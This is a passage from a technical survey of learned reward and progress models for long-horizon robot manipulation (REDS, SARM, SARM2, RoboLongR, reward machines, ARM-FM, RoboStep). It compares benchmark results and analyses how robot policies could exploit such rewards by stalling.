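DrS had one advantage, because a person identified the current subtask for it during practice. REDS inferred the subtask automatically, and people only had to reset the parts between episodes. Automatic inference is a practical benefit, even if the performance gap overstates the difference between the two designs.

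Kim and colleagues did not test the subtask index alone as the reward, though they could have, since a person was already identifying the subtasks for DrS. Running the same 150 episodes with that reward would have shown how much of the improvement came from REDS's guidance within subtasks and how much from counting subtasks correctly.

### Why One Leg has such a small distance

Kim and colleagues compared the learned rewards of REDS, VIPER, Rank2Reward and ORIL with subtask labels. The last three showed weak correlations at best. The table compares REDS's results with the best of those three.

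| Task | REDS distance | REDS correlation | Best other correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Leg, real robot | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Opening a door, simulated | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Pushing a cube, simulated | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Sweeping a cube, simulated | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

REDS was closest to the labels on every task, but this test favours it because its training minimized the distance to labels of this kind, while the other methods had different objectives. On the four simulated tasks, Kim and colleagues also measured the distance to the benchmark's hand-written rewards, which REDS was not trained on. REDS still came closest, with distances between 0.47 and 0.54, so its lead does not depend entirely on the choice of labels.

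The favourable test cannot explain why the distance is so much smaller on One Leg than on the simulated tasks, because all five rows use subtask labels. One possible reason is that the test attempts on One Leg resembled the training data. Both the test attempts and the 200 extra attempts in REDS's training set came from a policy trained on demonstrations. On Meta-World, the extra training data came from agents that were still learning. The One Leg model also had a second camera and sharper images.

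Kim and colleagues do not state who labelled the One Leg test attempts. If they used REDS's automatic labelling, even if they corrected some labels by hand, part of the agreement would follow from how the labels were made.

A distance of 0.07 also does not show that REDS rewards screwing accurately, because a subtask that the test policy rarely or never reached has little or no effect on the result. Replacing CLIP's image features with features from a model trained on first-person videos of people's actions did not fix REDS's problem with screwing.

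### A later test on folded shirts

Chen and colleagues later used T-shirt folding to compare REDS with SARM, a reward model that estimates both the subtask and the progress within it. On demonstrations in which people steered two robot arms, REDS had an average squared error of 0.036 against the labelled progress, compared with 0.009 for SARM. They also used each model to classify 36 attempts by a real robot as successes, partial successes or failures. Scored as correct answers minus wrong answers, divided by 36, REDS got 0.16 and SARM 0.94.

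Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of REDS's reward. The penalty for not rising adds a mild upward trend, but the reward still jumps at each new subtask and changes little in between.

The error on the demonstrations fits this explanation. In Chen and colleagues' larger set of recordings, folding takes 55% of the time on average, and the labelled progress rises from 0.35 to 0.90 during that subtask. A reward that identified all five subtasks perfectly but stayed constant within each would still have an error of roughly 0.026 to 0.045, depending on how its steps were spaced. The error of REDS falls within that range, so it doesn't necessarily mean that REDS confused the subtasks.

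Chen and colleagues also blame unstable labels based on elapsed time. This criticism applies to ReWiND but not to the original REDS, which learns from the subtask index and the order of frames.

The score of 0.16 for REDS does not match the breakdown in the same table, which shows that REDS correctly identified 12 of 12 successes, 8 of 12 partial successes and 7 of 12 failures. That makes 27 right and 9 wrong, for a score of (27 − 9)/36 = 0.50, the same score and breakdown reported for ReWiND. A score of 0.16 would require about 21 correct answers. Either the score or the breakdown must be wrong, but SARM, with 35 correct answers, is well ahead in both cases.

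Chen and colleagues tested how well the models judged recordings, but did not train a robot with REDS's reward. A staircase-shaped reward hurts more in their test, which depends on exact progress scores, than it might in reinforcement learning, where a small but steady rise can be enough to guide an agent. They trained REDS on their own labelled demonstrations, leaving out any with mistakes, and made its transformer the same size as SARM's. Kim and colleagues had also trained their version on failed attempts.

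## Reward models that estimate the subtask and the progress within it

REDS rewards a robot for reaching the next subtask but gives it little guidance on the way there. SARM, from September 2025, separately estimates which subtask the robot is on and how much of that subtask it has done. Together, these estimates give a progress score that can rise throughout the task. Several systems from 2026 build on this idea, and some, including SARM2 and RoboLongR, used their scores to train robots by reinforcement learning.

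### How SARM labels progress

Labels based on elapsed time give the same state different values in fast and slow recordings. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues had people mark where each subtask began and ended in the training videos. They then calculated the average share of a recording that each subtask takes, and used those shares to divide the scale from 0 to 1:

label = P + ατ

Here P is the sum of the average shares of the finished subtasks, α is the average share of the current subtask, and τ is the fraction of the current subtask's time that has passed in this recording.

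Suppose the training set contains two recordings of an arm attaching a table leg.

| | Pick up leg | Insert | Screw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 12 s (20%) | 12 s (20%) | 36 s (60%) | 60 s |
| Second recording | 12 s (10%) | 72 s (60%) | 36 s (30%) | 120 s |
| Average share | 15% | 40% | 45% | |

The leg is in the hole after 24 seconds of the first recording and 84 seconds of the second. Labels based on elapsed time would be 0.4 and 0.7 at these moments, but SARM's formula gives 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 for both. Halfway through insertion, the label is 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.35 in both recordings.

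Within a subtask, however, the label still rises in proportion to elapsed time. If the arm in the second recording spends 60 seconds missing the hole and then inserts the leg in another 12, the label reaches 0.15 + 0.40 × 60/72 = 0.48 before the arm has made any progress on the subtask. *ARM* (2026) raises this objection to SARM and several similar models, whose labels rise over time even when a demonstration contains retries and setbacks. Chen and colleagues discarded recordings with serious mistakes, which removes the worst labels but also the most useful examples of failure.

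A subtask's duration also determines its share of the score. In the larger set of shirt-folding recordings, folding accounts for 55% of the score and picking up the shirt only 5%. A quick but risky final step would therefore add little. Suppose that step accounted for 5% and the agent was rewarded for changes in the score. The agent would have a score of 0.95 before attempting the step, and if failure reduced the score to zero, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 95%.

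### Two networks, one score

SARM receives the first image of the episode, eight later images taken one second apart, the robot's joint positions and a description of the task. The eight later images span about eight seconds, compared with less than half a second for REDS on One Leg. One network estimates the probability of each subtask, and SARM picks the most likely. A second network estimates τ from that choice and the images. The label formula then turns the two estimates into a score.

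If the first network predicts the wrong subtask, it can cause a large error in the score. In the table-leg example, an arm halfway through insertion should score 0.35. If the first network predicts screwing and the second still outputs 0.5, the score becomes 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.78.

Because the training recordings are of successful attempts, Chen and colleagues borrowed a technique from ReWiND to give the networks examples of lost progress. They appended up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to some training sequences, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

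The SARM paper compares its model with other reward models on shirt folding, including VLC and VICtoR, using unseen demonstrations and 36 attempts by a real robot. VLC trains a vision-language model to score later frames higher. VICtoR compares images with the instruction to identify the current motion and its progress.

| Model | Squared error on demonstrations | Successes identified | Partial successes identified | Failures identified |
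|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 0.083 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| VICtoR | 0.079 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| GVL | 0.064 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| REDS | 0.036 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| LIV | 0.021 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

SARM's advantage was smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, where it classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND classified 28. That task is shorter and has only three subtasks, one of them optional, so a subtask estimate can add less.

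Chen and colleagues also trained versions of SARM with parts missing. They had one set of 500 shirt recordings with coarse labels for five subtasks, and another set of 200 with finer labels for eight subtasks, five of which were separate folding motions. The full model learned from both sets.

| Version | Squared error on demonstrations | Attempts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine labels only | 0.027 | 20 of 36 |
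| Coarse labels only | 0.013 | 32 of 36 |
| Both, without reversed frames | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| Both, with reversed frames | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |

The poor result for fine labels may be due to the recordings rather than the level of detail. The two sets contain different recordings, and Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the finely labelled set being smaller and less varied. A fair test would label the same recordings both ways. The comparison does suggest that when labelling time is limited, labelling more recordings helps more than adding detail to the labels.

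The reversed frames made no useful difference on demonstrations, where progress rarely goes backwards, but without them the model rated real attempts too highly. The spacing of the images mattered even more. SARM sorted only 27 attempts correctly when the images were half a second apart instead of one second, and 28 when they were two seconds apart.

### Folding shirts with weighted demonstrations

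Chen and colleagues then used SARM to improve behaviour cloning by having the policy learn more from the better parts of 200 hours of mixed-quality shirt-folding demonstrations. For each sequence of 25 actions, they measured how much the progress score rose. Sequences with a rise above 0.01 got full weight in training, those with a fall got none, and those with smaller rises got a partial weight that depended on the recent average. At 30 actions per second, a steady rise of 0.01 per sequence would complete the task in about 83 seconds, so full weight went to unusually fast work.

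The table shows the results after 40,000 training steps, with 12 trials for each starting condition. All the policies started from π0, a general robot model.

| Training | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all 200 hours | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 |
| Plain cloning, the 20 hours of recordings under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND's score | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
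| Weighted by SARM's score | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

Comparing against plain cloning on all 200 hours overstates the gain, because discarding slow recordings alone raised success on flat shirts to 58%, or 7 of 12 trials. With so few trials, the gap between 7 and 10 successes could be luck. The result for crumpled shirts is much stronger, since neither kind of plain cloning ever succeeded.

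But the shirt results do not show that SARM's score would remain accurate if an agent were optimising it, because the policy copied movements that people had made while folding shirts, and SARM only determined how much each movement counted. A reinforcement learning agent would also try movements that no person made, and it would repeat any that the model scored too highly. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and put it in the corner where finished shirts go. ReWiND gave this attempt a high score, but SARM did not. An error like ReWiND's would distort a few weights in weighted cloning, but in reinforcement learning it could teach the robot to put crumpled shirts in the corner.

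Chen and colleagues ran one small reinforcement learning experiment, in which a simulated arm had to reach a cube and lift it into a target area. They report that SARM's reward improved the policy. However, the policy already had a high success rate from behavior cloning, and the task has only two subtasks, so the policy had little opportunity to stall.

*Unfolding Robotics* (Hugging Face, 2026) used SARM to rank and weight demonstrations for its own shirt-folding robot. To avoid labelling subtasks, the team treated the whole task as a single stage and took the progress labels from the frame number. This removes the feature that distinguishes SARM from a model trained on elapsed time. The finished robot folded shirts with a 90% success rate, but the team had also improved the data and the training, so that figure is weak evidence for SARM's effectiveness.

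### SARM2: shared action types and practice on the robot

SARM needs new subtask labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) replaced those labels with 21 types of action that occur in many tasks, such as picking up, placing, inserting, folding and wiping. A network trained on 66 hours of video from 100 tasks identified the action type correctly 85% of the time on ten test tasks, ranging from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella.

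An action type is less informative than a subtask. A robot that clears eight plates picks up and places a plate eight times, so "placing" does not indicate how many plates remain. SARM2 uses the action type to choose which of several small networks estimates overall progress. Removing the action types raised the squared error on demonstrations from 0.020 to 0.034.

SARM2 also abandons SARM's label formula. For frame t of a demonstration with T frames, the label is

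−(T − t)/T

which equals t/T − 1. This is elapsed time again, shifted to run from −1 to 0. Chen and colleagues found it easier to adapt to attempts of different lengths. Its average error was still lower than that of ReWiND (0.036), which also learns from elapsed time, so the gain must come from the network's design. Chen and colleagues put the reduction in error at 80%. That roughly fits the comparison with Robometer before any extra training (0.093), but against ReWiND the reduction is 44%.

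Robots trained with SARM2 started from a policy cloned from demonstrations. That policy stayed fixed while reinforcement learning trained a smaller network to correct its actions, first on the demonstrations and then on the robot's own attempts. People spent two to three hours labelling about 100 early attempts, marking each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. SARM2 then scored each new batch of attempts without further labels. Training also used a separate reward for success, discounted so that faster successes counted for more.

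| Training | Shorts start flat | Shorts start crumpled | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations, SARM2 reward | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Then three rounds of practice, success reward only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Then three rounds of practice, Robometer reward | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
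| Then three rounds of practice, SARM2 reward | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

All three kinds of practice started from the policy in the second row. The Robometer model was trained further on the same tasks and labelled attempts, so SARM2's lead does not come from better data.

This is better evidence than the shirt experiment that a learned progress score can withstand optimisation. The policy changed in response to the score, ran on the robot, and improved over several rounds. The optimisation was still mild, because a strong penalty kept the corrections small and each round added at most about 100 attempts. The success reward also encouraged the policy to finish the task, independently of SARM2.

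The range of the score may also have helped. If the agent receives a score between −1 and 0 at every step, its total reward keeps falling until it finishes, so it cannot earn more by holding still near the end than by finishing promptly.

The reward model was still unreliable on the crumpled shorts. Chen and colleagues report that its score stayed flat or became noisy while the robot was spreading out the cloth, because the model could not detect whether each pull had made the shorts flatter. The policy therefore had little guidance in the part of the task where it needed the most.

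### RoboLongR and the empty drawer

RoboLongR (October 2026), by a different group whose first author is also named Chen, addresses tasks in which the current image does not show whether the robot did the earlier steps. For example, the final image looks nearly the same whether or not the robot put the object in the drawer before closing it, so the reward has to depend on what happened earlier.

Successful demonstrations contain no examples of this mistake. Chen and colleagues create them by cutting each demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones, so that open, insert, close becomes open, close, insert. The labels stay the same up to the swap and are zero from there on. Each movement in the altered video is correct on its own, so the model has to learn from the order.

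Detecting subtasks done in the wrong order requires memory. RoboLongR's network uses a history of 100 frames and keeps a running summary of everything earlier in the episode.

The third component corrects the reward model during the robot's practice. The system flags any failed attempt whose score rose above 0.65 at some point. Three flagged attempts in a row at the same task trigger an update that pushes the scores for all three towards zero. The method needs no labels beyond success or failure, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also lowers the scores for anything the robot did correctly, such as opening the drawer.

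The model may learn to detect the cuts in the reordered videos instead of the wrong order. To check, Chen and colleagues made other videos by replacing a segment with the matching segment from a different demonstration, which adds cuts but keeps the order. The average score fell by only 0.05 for these videos, compared with 0.40 for the reordered ones. ReWiND's score fell by only 0.04 for the reordered videos. The control helps but is imperfect, because the replacement segments were chosen to fit and probably left less visible cuts, and because RoboLongR's training data included similar replacements labelled as correct.

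The main test covered 18 long simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Each policy started from 20 demonstrations of its task, and all but the first then practised for 200,000 time steps.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.8% |
| Sparse reward | 6.8% |
| LIV | 2.9% |
| Subtask prediction with a penalty for going backwards | 20.1% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% |
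| RoboLongR | 31.8% |

RoboLongR beat ReWiND, the strongest alternative reward, by 9.2 percentage points, a much smaller lead than it had over cloning. Its lead over ReWiND was larger on tasks whose steps must happen in a fixed order (37.8% against 23.6%) than on tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table (25.9% against 21.6%). That fits the method's purpose. Reordering can also penalise an order that would have worked, which may reduce the gain on flexible tasks.

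Removing the reordered segments lowered success to 24.3%, the largest drop of any component. Removing the correction lowered it to 28.4%, and removing the long-term memory to 28.9%. The memory had a small effect, probably because the network still received 100 frames. On four tasks with a real arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. In the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2.

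### Why didn't RoboLongR's agents stall?

RoboLongR gives the agent its progress score at every step, and the episode ends at success without a bonus. Suppose the arm has reached a score of 0.9 and can either finish at once or hold still for 400 steps. With γ at 0.99, holding earns

0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 88

while finishing at once earns at most 1. By the stall inequality, holding is clearly the better policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to leave the task unfinished and note that the correction does not remove it.

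Success nevertheless rose to four times the level of cloning. One reason may be that most of the cloned policy's attempts failed, and many of them probably failed early. Compare three attempts in an episode of up to 500 steps:

| Attempt | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 for all 500 steps | 20 |
| Scores 0.5 for 150 steps, then finishes | 39 |
| Scores 0.5 for 150 steps, then holds at 0.9 for 350 steps | 58 |

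The reward ranks the last two in the wrong order, but it correctly ranks both above getting stuck at the start. An agent that usually gets stuck early can therefore improve a lot before this error matters. Once it reaches the later steps more often, habits copied from demonstrations may be enough for it to finish the task.

Training also lasted only 200,000 steps, enough for 400 full-length episodes of 500 steps. A policy that has learned to keep moving may need more attempts than that to learn that stopping earns more reward.

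The correction would also lower the reward for stalling. An arm that holds at 0.9 until time runs out has failed with a score above 0.65, and three such failures in a row would trigger the correction. But this cannot be the main explanation, because success was still 28.4% without the correction. ReWiND's reward had no correction either, and its agents also outperformed cloning.

Some agents may still have stalled. Two thirds of the simulated trials failed, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many of those ended with the arm staying in a position that scored highly. The typical failures they list for the real arm include missed grasps, early releases, collisions and inaccurate placements, which suggests that stalls were not the most common problem there. Longer training would be a better test for stalling. If the return kept rising while the success rate fell, the agents would be learning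 to stall.

The incentive would be easy to change. One option is a separate success signal, which agents in *RARM*'s experiments received alongside each learned reward. Another is to subtract 1 from RoboLongR's score, as SARM2's range effectively does. Holding at 0.9 for 400 steps would then give a return of about −10, and finishing at once would give 0. However, RoboLongR also ends episodes after certain failures, so an arm making slow progress could fail on purpose to avoid further negative rewards. Those failures would need their own penalty.

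### Scores that stay high when the robot fails

RoboLongR corrects its reward only after a whole attempt has failed. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the moment when an attempt goes wrong. It argues that models trained only on good demonstrations, even with reversed or shortened copies, score real failures too highly because their training data contains no real failures.

ProgressFlip gets its examples of failure from attempts in which a person took over from a robot in trouble. The takeover marks the point where the attempt goes from getting nowhere to making progress. The model compares two images from the same attempt and estimates the progress between them, from −1 to 1. For demonstrations and recoveries, the training target is the time between the images. For the period before a takeover, the model only has to output a number below a small negative threshold.

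The looser target matters because some failures lose more progress than others. A robot that freezes loses none, while one that drops an object may lose a lot, and nobody measured how much. When Gu and colleagues used exact negative targets instead, the model's score for detecting failures on a table-clearing task fell from 91.8 to 60.1, where 50 is chance. A drawback is that the failure period starts at the beginning of the subtask, so good movements before the mistake also count as failures.

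On real-robot recordings, ProgressFlip's score dropped at 85.4% of failures, while the score from SARM, trained on the same tasks, dropped at 50.6%. Gu and colleagues then used each model's score to weight the training data, giving extra weight to subtasks in which the robot often failed.

| Training | Making a whiskey sour (17 subtasks) | Clearing a table (21 subtasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning expert demonstrations | 0% | 6.7% |
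| Cloning with human takeovers included | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Weighted by SARM's score | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Weighted by ProgressFlip's score | 76.7% | 90.0% |

Policies trained with SARM's score succeeded more often than the policy in the first row, but no more often than those trained by simply adding the takeovers. This result is less favourable to SARM than its developers' own tests, and it comes from much longer tasks with many real failures. ProgressFlip's gain also depended on the extra weight for difficult subtasks. With SARM's original weighting rule, ProgressFlip's score led to success rates of 46.7% and 66.7%. As in the shirt experiment, these policies copied recorded actions, so no agent could exploit the score.

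*Dream2Reward* (2026) needs no examples of failure. Its model predicts how the scene should change next and penalises moving the wrong way, moving too far or not moving. Its tests included reinforcement learning, and it reports that agents exploited errors in the reward less often.

### When earlier work comes undone

A failure can cost the robot its current subtask or something it finished earlier. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, handle the first case. Each of K subtasks gets an equal share of the score:

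score = (k + p)/K

where k is the number of subtasks completed and p is the progress within the current one. In a model-aeroplane task with nine subtasks, a robot halfway through the seventh scores 6.5/9, or about 0.72. If it drops the screw it is inserting, p returns to zero and the score falls to 6/9, or about 0.67. Equal shares also prevent a quick final step from becoming almost worthless, as it can under SARM's formula.

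To produce these labels, people mark where subtasks end and where the robot is struggling or losing progress, and a program calculates the scores. This took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for entering scores directly. After training on 15 labelled recordings per task, Grana had the lowest error of the models tested on five assembly tasks with up to 18 subtasks. But the formula assumes that completed subtasks stay complete, so if the robot knocks off a wing it attached earlier, the score won't fall below 6/9 as it should.

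Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, take that credit away. Their labels give each type of action a fixed weight based on how long it usually takes. An action that advances the task earns its full weight, and an attempt that only engages the object earns half, temporarily. An action that undoes earlier work removes the credit for that work:

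net credit = credit earned − credit for the actions it undoes

Progress within a subtask is the credit the robot still has, divided by the total it needs. Suppose grasping a cube has a weight of 0.4 and placing it 0.6. During a failed grasp, progress rises to 0.2, then returns to 0 when the cube slips away. A successful grasp raises it to 0.4, and placing the cube raises it to 1. If the arm later knocks the cube off while working on another cube, the labels remove the 0.6 for placing it, even though the robot earned that credit in an earlier subtask.

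Xu and colleagues trained a model called NimCritic on more than 800 hours of robot and human video labelled this way. On VPB, an existing public benchmark, it correctly judged whether the task was complete 82% of the time, compared with 50% for GVL running on GPT-6-Sol. It also scored higher overall at following the rise and fall of progress, with 0.77 against GVL's 0.73. But GVL did slightly better on attempts where progress went backwards, which are the cases the new labels should help with most. On those attempts, GVL scored 0.71 against NimCritic's 0.66 for familiar tasks, and 0.69 against 0.67 for unfamiliar ones.

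The way NimCritic combines its estimates may be part of the reason. A vision-language model splits the video into subtasks, and NimCritic scores each one separately. Each finished subtask keeps the score it had when it ended, so the total still includes credit for a cube that falls later, which the labels remove. NimCritic also weights each subtask by its length in the video, so a subtask on which the robot wastes time counts for more. Because those weights depend on the length of the whole recording, the total is available only after the attempt ends. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the score. A reward for live practice would have to check during the attempt whether earlier subtasks were still complete.

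## Rewards that switch when a subtask is verified as complete

SARM and most of its successors re-estimate the current subtask from recent images. The alternative is to store the subtask and change it only when a check confirms that the robot has finished it or lost it. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a standard way to do this, the *reward machine*. A reward machine is a small automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them). Its current state records which subtasks are done and determines which reward applies.

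### A reward machine for the table leg

The designer first lists events that a program can detect, such as the leg dropping. At every time step, a *labelling function* checks which of these events are true. The machine's current state and the events determine the next state and the reward. The table shows a machine for the last three subtasks of One Leg.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
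|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The gripper holds the leg | Insert | 0.2 |
| Insert | The leg drops | Grasp | −0.2 |
| Insert | The leg sits in the hole and the gripper has let go | Tighten | 0.3 |
| Tighten | The leg is tight | End | 1 |

If none of the listed events occurs, the state stays the same and the reward is zero. The arm therefore earns 0.2 for picking up the leg, nothing for holding it afterwards, and a total of 1.5 for completing the whole task.

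With the penalty in the second row, picking up the leg and dropping it again earns a total reward of zero, so the agent cannot exploit the loophole that the simulated cyclist did.

The penalty also discourages some worthwhile risks. Suppose the arm is holding the leg and an attempt to finish succeeds with probability p. Success gives a reward of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while failure gives −0.2 and leaves the leg out of reach. Ignoring discounting, trying has a higher expected reward than holding when 1.3p is greater than 0.2(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.13. This threshold is much lower than the 0.8 calculated earlier for a reward based only on the change in a progress score, because finishing earns a large separate reward here.

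The rewards in this machine are single numbers, but a state can also select a reward function. In the Insert state, for example, the function could reward the arm for bringing the leg closer to the hole. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the machine this way. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also includes a rejecting state for failures that the agent cannot undo.

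A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. The machine for a robot clearing eight plates needs a separate state for each number of plates cleared.

### Why the policy must see the machine's state

Suppose the leg is standing in its hole with the gripper around it. In the Insert state, letting go completes the subtask and earns a reward of 0.3. In the Tighten state, letting go earns nothing, and the arm should turn the leg instead. The camera image can be the same in both states. If the two states are equally common, a network that predicts the immediate reward for letting go from the image alone will learn to predict 0.15, which is wrong in both states.

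Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Reaching the office earns 1 if the agent has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knows only its position cannot tell whether to walk towards the coffee or the office. The reward is not *Markovian* in the environment's state, because it also depends on what happened earlier. It becomes Markovian once the policy receives both the environment's state and the reward machine's state, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms then apply without changes.

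Knowing the machine's rules also lets an agent learn more from each movement. In the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent calculates the reward and next state that each movement would have produced from every one of the machine's states, and trains on all of the results. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee still learns how to get there. This probably helps less in assembly, because an arm that has never inserted the leg has no experience of turning it.

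### ARM-FM: reward machines written by a language model

Designing a reward machine by hand takes expertise. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to write the states, the rewards and the code that detects events. A second copy of the model reviewed the draft and flagged needed corrections. GPT-4o also described each state in words, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives a numerical version of the current description, so it can reuse what it learned for one key when a new task involves another.

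The machine in the table uses the reward values that ARM-FM produced for DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent takes a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. On three harder grid games, agents trained with ARM-FM's rewards earned nearly the maximum score, while the alternatives made no progress. An agent trained with ARM-FM's rewards also learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond in a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, where an agent given only the sparse reward barely progressed.

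Creus Castanver and colleagues also tested whether a single policy could learn up to ten grid tasks at once. Performance stayed high only when the policy received both the machine's rewards and a description of the machine's current state. With the rewards alone, the policy learned several tasks but performed worse because its input did not show which subtask was active.

On five simulated robot tasks from Meta-World, the machine's rewards mostly led to higher success rates than a sparse reward. But with the first version, the arm grasped the object and did not move it to its target. A person fixed this by rescaling the rewards without changing the events. This may have worked because larger rewards for later steps make it worthwhile for the arm to risk losing its grasp, even at a lower chance of success. Dividing a task into subtasks is therefore not enough if the reward amounts are wrong.

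Creus Castanver and colleagues state that their machines leave the best policy unchanged under two conditions. No loop through the machine's states may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can earn without finishing. The table-leg machine meets both conditions, yet an arm with a 10% chance of success earns more by holding the leg than by trying. A sparse reward would always favour trying. The claim is therefore too strong for tasks in which an attempt can fail permanently.

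The published Meta-World machine also breaks the first condition. It gives a reward of 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 when the arm lets go and the machine returns to its starting state, so each loop gains 0.2. With γ at 0.99, repeating the loop every three steps would be worth about 6.9, while a complete success earns at most 2.9 from the machine. But a gripper takes time to open and close, and repeating a ten-step loop would be worth only about 2.2, so the agents may have had no reason to exploit the loop.

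### RoboStep: a local reward for each subtask

ARM-FM's event code reads exact information from the game or simulator, such as which object the agent is carrying. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, let a vision-language model confirm each subtask from camera images instead. (This is a different group from the one behind AlphaNIST.)

RoboStep works in four steps:

1. Before training, GPT-5.5 receives the task description and a list of the simulator's measurements, such as object positions. It divides the task into ordered subtasks. For each one it writes a local reward, a bonus and a description of what completion looks like.
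2. During training, only the current subtask's local reward is active. The policy also receives the subtask index.
3. When the simulator's measurements suggest that the subtask may be complete, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares the current image with the start of the episode, and sometimes with recent frames. It answers success, failure or unknown.
4. If the answer is success, the bonus is paid once, the index goes up by one and the next local reward takes over. Any other answer leaves everything as it was.

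The reward at each time step is

r = D_z + b_z e + P

Here z is the current subtask, D_z its local reward and b_z its bonus. The value of e is 1 at the moment the checker accepts the subtask and 0 otherwise. P contains safety terms that apply throughout the task. The local reward for subtask i is

D_i = s_i × clip[γ_i φ_i(now) − φ_i(one step earlier)] + M_i(now)

where φ_i measures progress within the subtask, s_i sets the scale, and clip limits extreme values. M_i rewards the robot for maintaining a condition it needs, such as a firm grip. The bracket resembles potential-based shaping, but the guarantee does not carry over, because clipping, switching and M_i all prevent the added rewards from cancelling.

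Suppose M_i gives a reward of 0.1 per step for holding the leg during the grasping subtask. If all the local rewards are active at once, holding the leg for another 100 steps adds 10 to the total reward. With switching, the arm receives the grasping bonus once, and then the 0.1 per step stops.

But the insertion subtask also needs a firm grip, so its own M_i may pay for holding the leg. Suppose this is the last subtask, and the arm earns m per step until the leg is in and then a final bonus of b. Leaving aside the progress reward, the stall inequality means that even an arm certain to succeed gains by inserting the leg only when

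b > m/(1 − γ)

For a peg-insertion task, the final bonus is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, so m must be below 0.2. If γ were 0.99, m would have to be below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the values of M_i for this task. RoboStep removes the reward for staying in a finished subtask, but the arm could still stall in the next one.

### Does switching help?

To isolate the effect of switching, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the same local rewards, either switching between them or keeping them all active at once. They also varied whether the policy saw the subtask index. They tested ten Meta-World tasks, five ManiSkill tasks and three from SoftGym, a collection of simulated tasks with cloth, rope and water. They used rules based on simulator measurements to determine when each subtask was complete. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations across training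 runs.

| Reward | Index visible | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Yes | 92.2 ± 3.2 | 62.0 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 1.5 | 67.8 |
| All at once | Yes | 62.9 ± 3.2 | 21.6 ± 2.4 | 44.0 ± 5.1 | 42.8 |
| Switching | No | 46.4 ± 0.9 | 44.4 ± 4.9 | 49.8 ± 1.7 | 46.9 |
| All at once | No | 53.0 ± 5.2 | 20.0 ± 5.3 | 47.6 ± 3.6 | 40.2 |

Switching raised the average by 25 percentage points when the policy could see the index, but by less than 7 when it could not. Without the index, switching did worse on Meta-World than giving all the rewards at once, though with three training runs that difference could be chance. The much larger drop from 92.2% to 46.4% when Zhang and colleagues hid the index is less likely to be chance. It fits the theory, because a switching reward gives different amounts in situations that look identical to a policy without the index.

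The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although the benchmarks contain different numbers of tasks. If each task counts equally instead, switching reaches about 77% and the all-at-once reward 48% with the index visible. Without the index, switching reaches 46% and the all-at-once reward 43%.

The switching reward includes the bonuses and the all-at-once reward does not, so the test can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of the bonuses. Testing a version with switching but no bonuses would separate them. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how the failed attempts ended, so we can't tell from the lower scores whether agents under the all-at-once reward stalled.

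The index matters less when the policy has other difficulties. On five ManiSkill tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on features from camera images and the robot's joint readings, without exact object positions. It succeeded in 37.2% of attempts with the index and 37.1% without it, though in both versions a second network used only during training received the index. Locating objects in the images was probably the main obstacle.

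### The comparison on 75 tasks

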